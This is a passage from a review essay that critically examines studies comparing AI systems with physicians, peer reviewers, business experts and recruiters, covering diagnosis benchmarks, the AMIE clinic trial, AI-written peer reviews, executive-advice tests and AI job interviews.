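*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174

people in each of the two groups at the final measurement. If as many dropped out as in the Swedish feedback groups, the researchers would have to recruit about 320 per group. Showing that the AI is better by a modest 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 per group at the end, or more than 700 at the start.

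## Clinical judgement: diagnosis and treatment decisions

Few trials of AI, in counselling or in medicine, have followed the people it advises. Most comparisons of AI with doctors score a written answer about a patient neither has met. A doctor making a diagnosis weighs symptoms that fit several illnesses and lists the candidates (a differential diagnosis). This is a useful test of judgement because a scan or biopsy often shows later which candidate was right. Treatment decisions are harder to score because nobody can see how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

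### Written cases and emergency records

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known claim that AI outperforms doctors. The study tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, two early reasoning models, in six experiments and reported "consistent superhuman performance" in every one. *Science* published it in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The new abstract says only that the AI outperformed the physicians in all the experiments.

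Even the milder wording is too strong for some of the results. Three of the experiments with written cases gave these scores:

| Task | Physicians | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the reasoning in 20 teaching cases | Perfect score on 28 of 80 answers | Perfect score on 78 of 80 |
| Choosing the next steps in five cases | 34% (median) | 89% |
| Diagnosing six unpublished cases | 74% (median) | 97% |

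The lead on the six unpublished cases was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 40.9 points. In the teaching cases, the AI was also not significantly better than the physicians at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must rule out. Most of the "hundreds of physicians" in the abstract come from another experiment, in which 553 clinicians estimated the probability of diseases. o1-preview did about as well as the older GPT-4 in that experiment, and its clearest lead over the clinicians was on one heart case.

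The model's lead in choosing next steps is very large, but the commentator allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that it can't be cleanly attributed to a better model. The graders awarded points from a list, which can favour an answer that mentions every reasonable option over one that gives only what the doctor would do. The physicians' scores also came from an earlier study rather than a direct comparison with this model.

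The experiment closest to real work used the records of 76 randomly chosen patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The AI and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, using only the text available at that stage. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who wrote them. The table shows how often the AI's and each physician's lists included the correct diagnosis or something very close.

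| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI led the better physician by nine patients at triage, when the record contained the least information, and by two at admission. The blinding seems to have worked fairly well. One scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%, although the first scorer was right about nine times in ten when they did guess.

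This is good evidence that o1 could offer a useful second opinion from a written record, but weak evidence about emergency doctors in general, because the comparison group was only two people. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objects to the press release's claim that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", because nobody in the study made decisions in real time or managed a patient. Brodeur and colleagues accept much of this, and point out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately, which may not require the exact diagnosis.

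### Choosing which tests to order

A written case supplies facts that a doctor would normally have to look for. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), removed some of this help from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or physician started with only two or three sentences about each patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied each result only on request, and made up a plausible one if the published case didn't include that test. Another model judged the final diagnosis, and its verdicts agreed well with those of physicians.

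Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests.

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
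| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel mainly lowered costs, since o3 was nearly as accurate without it. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this directly and reached the diagnosis for $795, whereas o3 alone ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong.

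The AI beat all 21 physicians, the best of whom was right 41% of the time. If the physicians were a random sample, the calculation used for the detective game would support the claim that the AI is better than about 87% of such doctors.

But the doctors in this comparison were generalists working alone from memory. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care physicians, who would normally refer cases like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines because the cases are online, and the doctors had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. They acknowledge these limits and ask whether such an AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team, but they can't answer that from this study. A fairer test would use unpublished cases, so that the doctors could search freely, and would include a group of specialists who could confer.

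The choice of cases also favours a system that looks hard for something unusual. All the patients were ill, and the journal had chosen them because they were difficult and instructive. A system that sent healthy people for unnecessary scans would lose no accuracy in this test but would do harm in an ordinary clinic.

### From patient actors to patients

Google's AMIE is a conversational system that interviews patients. In its early studies, trained actors played patients and consulted both AMIE and primary care physicians by text chat. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises three of these studies.

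| Consultations with actors | Measure | Physicians | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 scenarios (Tu and colleagues, 2025) | Correct diagnosis among the first three | 76% | 90% |
| Consultations with skin photographs, heart traces and documents (Saab and colleagues, 2026) | Correct diagnosis among the first three | 68% | 80% |
| 100 scenarios over several visits (Liévin and colleagues, 2026) | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

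AMIE also did better on manner. In the study by Tu and colleagues, specialist physicians rated it above the primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26, including measures of politeness and empathy. However, each study had only about 20 physicians, who were not used to consulting by text chat. Typed conversation deprives doctors of much of what they normally learn by listening to a patient's voice and examining the painful area, but it doesn't put a language model at any disadvantage.

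*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with real patients. One hundred adults with urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, while a physician watched and could intervene. The patients then saw a clinician as usual, in person or by video. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

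Eight weeks later, a panel of doctors read the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because no test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases analysed. In those cases, the standard was the opinion of a clinician who had usually been sent AMIE's list before the appointment.

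Blinded physicians found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses, or in whether their plans were safe and appropriate. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (*p* = 0.003) and better value (*p* = 0.004) than AMIE's. So AMIE's lead over doctors in the simulations did not appear when the doctors worked in their normal way.

The study doesn't show that AMIE and the clinicians were equally skilled, because it compares two ways of working. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical records, and many had also read the patient's conversation with AMIE. Without the records or an examination, AMIE had good reason to keep more possibilities open and suggest more tests, which would make its plans less practical. The researchers also shortened AMIE's longer lists of diagnoses so that the raters wouldn't recognise them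 as AMIE's. AMIE might do better with the same information as the clinicians.

On four measures, including empathy, the physicians who read the conversations rated AMIE higher than the patients did, and the patients' ratings tended to be lower than those from actors in earlier studies. Fewer than half of the patients thought that AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential, though most would have been happy to use it again.

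### Newer models against doctors

Most of these studies used models that companies have since replaced. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with eight physicians in Poland. It used 150 invented primary care cases in Polish, based on common conditions, with a language model playing the patient. The main purpose was to test Doctorina, a commercial system that patients consult directly. Six of the study's nine authors have ties to Doctorina, including a co-founder who is its chief medical officer.

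Reviewers rated the proposed tests (the diagnostic workup) and the initial treatment from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor). The study converts the average rating into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (5 − average rating) / 4.

| | Correct main diagnosis | Workup score | Treatment score | Treatment rated very poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 | 2.0% |
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 | 1.3% |
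| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 | 11.3% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 | 6.0% |

The physicians' workup score of 66.9 corresponds to an average rating of about 2.3, between "good" and "adequate". Claude's 90.3 corresponds to about 1.4.

The gap is large, but the reviewers could see whether an answer came from a physician or an AI. In addition, different reviewers rated the general models more than two months after the physicians' session, so part of the difference between Claude and the physicians could come from the reviewers' standards. The company's interest can't explain why Claude scored higher than Doctorina on workup and treatment, but it is a reason for caution about the physicians' scores, because low ones make Doctorina look better.

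Three of the eight physicians were still in training. Each physician handled 30 typed consultations in about six hours, or about 12 minutes per case, without reference works. If any main diagnosis on the reference list of plausible ones counts as acceptable, the physicians scored 85.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol (82.0%) and Gemini (78.7%). However, they were less likely than either model to name the intended condition.

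*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports another recent comparison, by Ferber and colleagues, in which an AI system worked through electronic records of emergency patients. It was right on 87.8% of the 311 cases used for the comparison, while ten physicians were right 78.1% of the time. The records were real, but the patients' side of the conversation was generated from hospital discharge summaries, and the cases covered only eight diagnoses.

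*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a much larger group of 60 practising physicians, who could choose cases in their own specialties. Six physicians answered each case, and the best models outscored an average of 5.7 of them. This means the models beat about 95% of individual answers, not that they outperformed 95% of physicians. Senior practitioners scored the answers on how well they followed the tradition, and nobody tested whether the treatments worked. The models' prescriptions also differed from the physicians' in herbs and doses, and some of the models' answers contained invented information.

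*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* describes an examination in prenatal diagnosis on which language models matched or beat a mid-career physician overall. But on questions that required combining a patient's history with test results, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. Only one doctor at each level took the examination, so the results can't show how specialists in general compare with AI.

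### When doctors and patients use the AI

A hospital is more likely to give its doctors an AI system than to replace them with one, so it needs to know how well doctors perform when they use AI. Three randomised studies summarised in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* tested this on written cases.

| Task | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
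| Treatment decisions, five cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 302 difficult cases (Google's PaLM 2, adapted for medicine) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Physicians with AI scored higher than physicians without it on all three tasks, although the difference on diagnostic reasoning was small enough to be due to chance. On both diagnostic tasks, physicians with AI scored lower than the AI alone, so they must sometimes have missed or rejected good suggestions. On treatment decisions, they scored almost as high as the AI alone.

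*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose written cases of rare diseases using either internet search alone or internet search plus their AI model, RaDaR. The 76 who finished had a median of four years' experience. Those with RaDaR took no longer and were right 49% of the time, compared with 28% for the others, a difference of 21 points (95% interval 11 to 32).

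The physicians with RaDaR were also more confident when they were wrong, reporting high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the search-only group. They therefore made high-confidence errors in about a third of all cases (0.51 × 65.9%), compared with about a fifth in the search-only group (0.72 × 27.1%), even though they made fewer errors overall. This could matter a great deal, because an unsure doctor will probably order another test or ask a colleague. Chen and colleagues did not follow any patients, so the trial can't show whether the extra correct diagnoses would do more good than the extra confident mistakes would do harm.

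Members of the public seem to gain less from AI help than doctors do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The three language models in the study identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the descriptions directly. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They did no better than people who used whatever source they liked, either at identifying relevant conditions or at choosing the right kind of care.

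The models had the relevant knowledge, but it did not reach the users, because some left out details the model needed and others did not act on a correct suggestion. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. AMIE was designed to lead the conversation by asking questions, and it passed its findings to a clinician, so the patient didn't have to decide which suggestion to believe. A model's high score on written cases is therefore poor evidence of what will happen when patients consult it on their own.

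Trials that measure patients' health are rare. Xie and colleagues cite a review that found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 were prospective randomised trials, which can best show whether AI affects care.

### What written cases leave out

Someone has already decided which facts matter in a written case, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that this tidying by clinicians may make AI look better than it would with the messy information of ordinary practice. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 written cases and found them weakest at differential diagnosis and stronger at the final diagnosis. This result is consistent with o1's large lead at triage, because doctors also do worse when they have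 little information. But it suggests that AI will do best on tests that supply all the findings and ask for the final diagnosis.

Simulated patients require some history-taking, but they are more cooperative than real ones. Nkansah and colleagues instructed theirs to answer briefly and truthfully. Real patients forget things, feel embarrassed or come about something other than what they told the receptionist. In the Boston clinic, two of the 114 people who started a conversation with AMIE had to drop out because they turned out to want to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, very few evaluations have tested whether language models can hold conversations with patients or write prescriptions.

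Nearly all these studies leave out the physical examination and responsibility for the decision. A doctor deciding whether to send home a patient with chest pain has to weigh the chance of a heart attack against a night in hospital, and will have to answer for a mistake. In a study, a wrong answer hurts nobody and an extra test often has no downside. This could make the physicians less careful than usual, and could also help an AI that recommends every reasonable test, which fits the finding that the clinicians' plans were more practical than AMIE's.

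Average scores can also hide rare but dangerous errors. In the Polish study, Gemini's treatment score of 62.9 was slightly higher than the physicians' 61.2. But reviewers rated 11.3% of Gemini's treatment plans as very poor, meaning highly likely to make the patient worse, compared with 6.0% of the physicians' plans. Gemini's average was still higher because fewer of its plans were rated merely poor. A patient would have good reason to prefer the physicians despite their lower average. The other four AI systems had fewer very poor plans than the physicians, so this is a reason to check each model separately.

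A benchmark called NOHARM tests for such errors directly, using 100 real requests from primary care doctors for a specialist's advice. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the 31 models tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's safety score was only moderately correlated with its scores on other benchmarks, so a high score for medical knowledge doesn't guarantee safe advice.

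Small studies can't rule out dangerous errors that happen only occasionally. The supervising physicians did not have to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations, which is encouraging, but if the true rate of conversations that needed stopping were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits during the study would include about 44 such conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop. They would also need to count doctors' dangerous errors in the same way, because patients who don't use the AI would see a doctor, and doctors sometimes make such errors too.

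## Professional judgement: reviewing research, advising executives and hiring

When a professional's judgement can't be checked against later events, researchers usually have to ask other professionals whether the AI or the human did better. Studies of this kind have produced conflicting results. King and Worthington (2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI wrote better reviews of research papers than well-paid experts in almost every comparison. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) reported in *EuroExec* that the best AI models solved only about half of a set of business problems, while experts solved over 90% of a sample of them. Differences in study design explain much of the conflict.

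### Well-paid reviewers against Claude

In peer review, a journal asks researchers in the same field to criticise a paper before publishing it. These reviewers are usually unpaid and busy. To find reviewers with a reason to do the job well, King and Worthington used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a full draft and suggest improvements before the author submits it. They had 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

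In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with the human one, seeing the pair in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each without knowing who had written the reviews.

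EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs and was inconsistent on the other two. The editors preferred it in 26 of their 30 judgements. In a separate check against the manuscripts, the AI's claims were judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the humans' claims. This check used the AI reviews written without tools.

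You usually can't infer much about the share of people an AI outperforms from its win rate, but you can when the rate is this close to 100%. If a tenth of the reviewers had been better than the AI by GPT-5.5's standards, the AI should have lost at least half of its pairings with them, or about seven, but it lost none. The editors' verdict supports a weaker claim, because even if their 30 judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the AI's win rate would run from about 70% to 95%.

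Because the editors had not read the manuscripts, they often couldn't tell whether a criticism was right, only whether it was clear, specific and plausible. GPT-5.5 also made its overall ranking from the two reviews alone, although Dolan reports that it still ranked the AI's review higher in at least 132 pairs when it later had the full manuscript. The check on claims partly makes up for this, but a claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so the check can catch misreadings but not a demand for an experiment that nobody in the field would run.

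AI judges can favour text written by AI, even when it comes from another company's model. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews still came out ahead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Together with the editors' votes, these checks make it unlikely that the AI reviews led only because the judges preferred AI prose.

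*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists other objections. The manuscripts were almost all quantitative or empirical, a language model chose the criteria for comparing the reviews, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields. The last objection matters most, because an editor from another field would struggle to notice when a fluent criticism misses the point. Erz uses language models to review his own drafts and still believes they are excellent at reviewing.

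The researchers' interests don't explain the result, because King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, and a finding that AI does the job better threatens that service. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* that King had set out to prove the value of human reviews. More seriously, King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review led to a better paper. Researchers could next give authors both reviews, without labels, and compare the resulting revisions.

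### Scoring each criticism separately

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist was matched to papers in their own subfield. The human criticisms came from the journals' official reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code, and search the web.

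The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had any significance, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism that got top marks on all three counted as "fully positive". The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
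|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 led the top-rated human reviewer by 11.6 percentage points on fully positive criticisms (95% interval 3.0 to 20.3). The other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. The comparison is demanding because the scientists chose the best of up to three human reviewers after reading the reviews.

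GPT-5.2's lead depends on the measure, however. When the scientists judged each review as a whole, they said GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases and thought the human better in the rest. One reason may be that the AI could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the average human review made about nine. Finding more problems doesn't in itself raise a reviewer's percentage. Across all papers, the ratings included 544 fully positive verdicts on the top-rated humans' criticisms and 259 on GPT-5.2's, so an author would have got about twice as much first-rate criticism from the human.

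Later evidence suggests that the limit of five criticisms did not inflate the AI's results by making it leave out its weaker points. When Kim and colleagues allowed a newer model, GPT-5.4, up to 15 criticisms instead of five, it made about twice as many, and the share rated fully positive did not fall. An AI scored these criticisms, but its verdicts agreed with the scientists' about as well as the scientists agreed with one another.

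The AI's advantage on evidence is less impressive than it looks, because its instructions required a supporting quotation for every criticism and the human reviewers had no such rule. This format probably also let the scientists tell which criticisms were the AI's.

The two studies seem to disagree about accuracy. King and Worthington found that the AI made about a third as many errors as the humans, while all three models in the *Nature* study were correct less often than the top-rated human. The difference depends partly on which humans the AI was compared with. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 86.2% is close to the midpoint between the best and worst human reviewers (85.7%), so it may have been about as accurate as a typical reviewer. The studies also defined errors differently. Scientists in the *Nature* study could reject a criticism because it was unclear or mistaken about the field, whereas the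 Harvard check looked only for conflict with the manuscript. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than the three models in the *Nature* study.

The scientists' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI did not know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the details needed to reproduce its analysis. An expert replied that teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep those details internal and nobody expects them in a paper. In another 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that the AI had called something missing when it was in the paper. In one case, the AI had overlooked an entire calibration procedure.

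The models did best at laborious checking, such as testing statistical assumptions and comparing a paper with its code. One expert was impressed that an AI had read the code, and admitted to not regularly doing so because it takes too long. Similarly, AI won in the debate experiments largely by producing more in the time available. Thorough checking is useful to an author whether or not it amounts to better judgement.

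### Several AI reviewers are worth less than several humans

Journals use more than one reviewer because each notices different problems. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. They estimated that 21% of the pairs made the same point when both reviewers were AIs, compared with 3% when both were human.

The sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference because human reviews are longer, which gives many more pairs of criticisms to compare. Multiplying each figure by the average length of a review gives the number of matches per criticism. An AI's criticism has about 0.21 × 4.2 ≈ 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and a human's has about 0.03 × 8.8 ≈ 0.3 in another human's. AI reviewers therefore repeat one another about three times as much as humans do. Together, the three models commented on the same parts of a paper as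 the humans in 83% of cases but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

Adding one AI to a human panel looks much more useful. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct, although the scientists rated them highly significant less often than those humans also made. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones. A journal that replaced all its reviewers with AI might get better reviews on average but lose criticisms that only one human would have made.

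King and Worthington summarise two comparisons at medical journals that point in opposite directions. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two blinded editors scored reviews of 40 manuscripts, and put those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini ahead of the human ones on five of seven criteria. The results may be compatible, because the first comparison measured the range of points raised and the second measured quality as rated by editors. Like the AI's consoling messages, a review can follow a familiar pattern and still be good.

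Reviews written by people are also getting harder to find for such comparisons. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. A researcher who treated all of these reviews as human would be comparing AI partly with itself. Many of the rapidPeer reviews predate ChatGPT, and King and Worthington found no change in style or quality over time.

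### Criticising a paper and deciding what to do with it

Reviewers help authors improve a paper and help editors decide whether to publish it. Turner thinks the Harvard result is relevant only to the first job, and that an accountable person should still decide what a field ought to read. The first job may also be easier for an AI, because an author can use its good suggestions and ignore the bad ones, while an editor has to make a single decision, weighing the paper's flaws against its importance.

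The evidence that AI is worse at deciding is mixed. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with the paid experts of The Unjournal, an organisation that evaluates research openly. Both rated 60 economics and social-science papers on seven criteria. On overall quality, GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers agreed with a human evaluator's at least as well as two humans' rankings agreed with each other. However, its ratings were bunched together, and it missed some of the concerns the experts had raised. Bunched ratings can still rank papers well, but they are less useful to a funder who wants to know how much better one paper is than another.

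Agreement with human reviewers is a low bar because they often disagree with each other. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI that agreed with each committee as much as they agreed with each other would still make very different choices from both, and we would not know whose choices were better.

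Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found a clearer human lead in *TASTE*, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, as judged by experts. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

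General progress in AI has therefore not carried over to this test, possibly because a finished paper contains most of what a reviewer needs, whereas the value of a proposal depends on results that don't exist yet. But the answers in *TASTE* are expert opinions, and a proposal that the experts passed over might have turned out better. The result shows that the models don't share these experts' taste, but showing that the experts' taste is better would require carrying out both proposals in a good number of pairs.

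### Advice for executives

Arnal and colleagues, who work for Sovrano AI, asked 47 people with business experience in Europe to write questions based on real cases. They wrote 413 questions in finance, marketing, business and product management, along with checklists of five to ten things that a good answer should contain. Six AI models answered the questions, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer "solved" a question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for qualities such as reasoning and clarity.

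Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. The experts' 92.4% comes from only 33 questions, for which the authors wrote their own ideal answers. A fair comparison would use only those 33, where the models did worse.

| On the 33 shared questions | Experts | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 92.4% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| Checklist met | 94.9% | 54.8% | 51.0% |
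| Average quality (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 | 3.80 |
| Ranked first of seven answers | 74.2% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The experts' lead is huge on the checklist but modest on quality, as one would expect if much of it came from their having written the checklist. In a published example, the head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo recommending one of three plans, two of which involve a large expansion into Italy. The checklist's eight requirements include a breakdown of capital spending for each of five years and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy. Neither is requested in the question. An AI answer that recommended one plan and gave financial reasons for rejecting the others met at most two of the requirements.

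A good adviser might know that a supervisory board would want those figures, but another expert given only the question might also have left them out of a one-page memo. In practice, an adviser could ask the client what the board expected, which the test did not allow.

The selection of questions also disadvantaged the AI. Arnal and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, try each question five times before accepting it. If its answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the question's author had to rewrite the question or the checklist. Authors typically needed about 30 attempts to get a question accepted. Nobody similarly screened out questions that human experts found easy.

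Some of the experts' lead is probably real. Other experts, who did not know which answer was human, ranked it first of seven in 74% of cases, compared with 14% expected by chance. They had also graded each answer against the checklist, so their rankings aren't fully independent evidence, but the checklist probably doesn't explain all of such a large preference. Arnal and colleagues could have tested how much it explains by asking a second expert to answer each question without seeing the checklist.

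Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 using tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it graded six recent models by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre, so the result depends partly on whether models are compared with staff or contractors.

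These tasks are closer to real work than exam-style questions are. But an employer's standard isn't a human baseline, because it doesn't show how often an employee's first attempt would meet it.

### How the designs differ

| | King and Worthington | Kim and colleagues | Arnal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggest improvements to a draft | Criticise a submitted paper | Recommend a course of action |
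| What the AI had | The manuscript, with web search in one condition | Manuscript, code and web search | A question of about 200 words, and no tools |
| Who set the criteria | A language model, according to Erz | The researchers | The people who wrote the human answers |
| Who judged | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | Scientists in the same subfield | Other business experts |
| Result | AI far ahead | Mixed against the top-rated human | Experts far ahead |

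The two lopsided results came from studies in which the winning side had a hand in the criteria. AI won almost everything on criteria that a language model helped to set, and human experts scored 95% on a checklist they had written themselves. The result was much closer in the third study, where researchers set the criteria and specialists judged. Three studies can't prove that the eventual scores depended on who set the criteria, since the tasks and models also differed, but the pattern is a reason to check who wrote the criteria before relying on a score.

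Missing context is another plausible explanation, because researchers write manuscripts for strangers, while business decisions depend on things that insiders know and seldom write down. The complaints about AI reviewers' ignorance of field norms fit this explanation. But Arnal and colleagues found that the models did relatively well at following local rules and customs, where an outsider should struggle, and worst at reasoning. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give the AI the company's files, let it question the client, and measure how much of the gap remains.

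### Job interviews, with hiring as the outcome

Hiring judgements can be tested by whether the new employee stays, which is a better criterion than experts' opinions. Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

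Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans, were 18% more likely to start a job, and were 17% more likely to be in the job 30 days later. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would lead to worse results. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78% of those given a choice chose the AI.

The retention figure covers all applicants, including those who never got a job, so it rises when more people are hired. Among those who started work, the share who stayed was about 1.17/1.18, or 99%, of the share in the group interviewed by humans. The benefit of the AI interviews was that they led recruiters to hire more people, which helps a firm that has trouble filling jobs.

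The AI collected information, and recruiters made the hiring decisions. The transcripts show that the AI's interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, and the recruiters gave those interviews higher scores. They also put more weight on the standardised test when deciding. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that AI can run a first interview for an entry-level job at least as well as working recruiters, but it did not test whether AI would choose better people. To test that, a firm would have to let the AI make the decisions for a random half of its applicants and compare how the two groups of employees performed over a year or more.

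## Moral and legal judgement, where experts disagree on the answer

Moral questions have no outcome that settles them, whereas a recruitment firm can check after 30 days whether its new employees have stayed. If a nurse reports a friend's mistake, people may learn everything that followed and still disagree about whether the nurse did right. A claim that AI has better moral judgement than most people therefore needs another criterion, and a poor judge can score highly on each of the available ones.

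### Substitutes for an answer key

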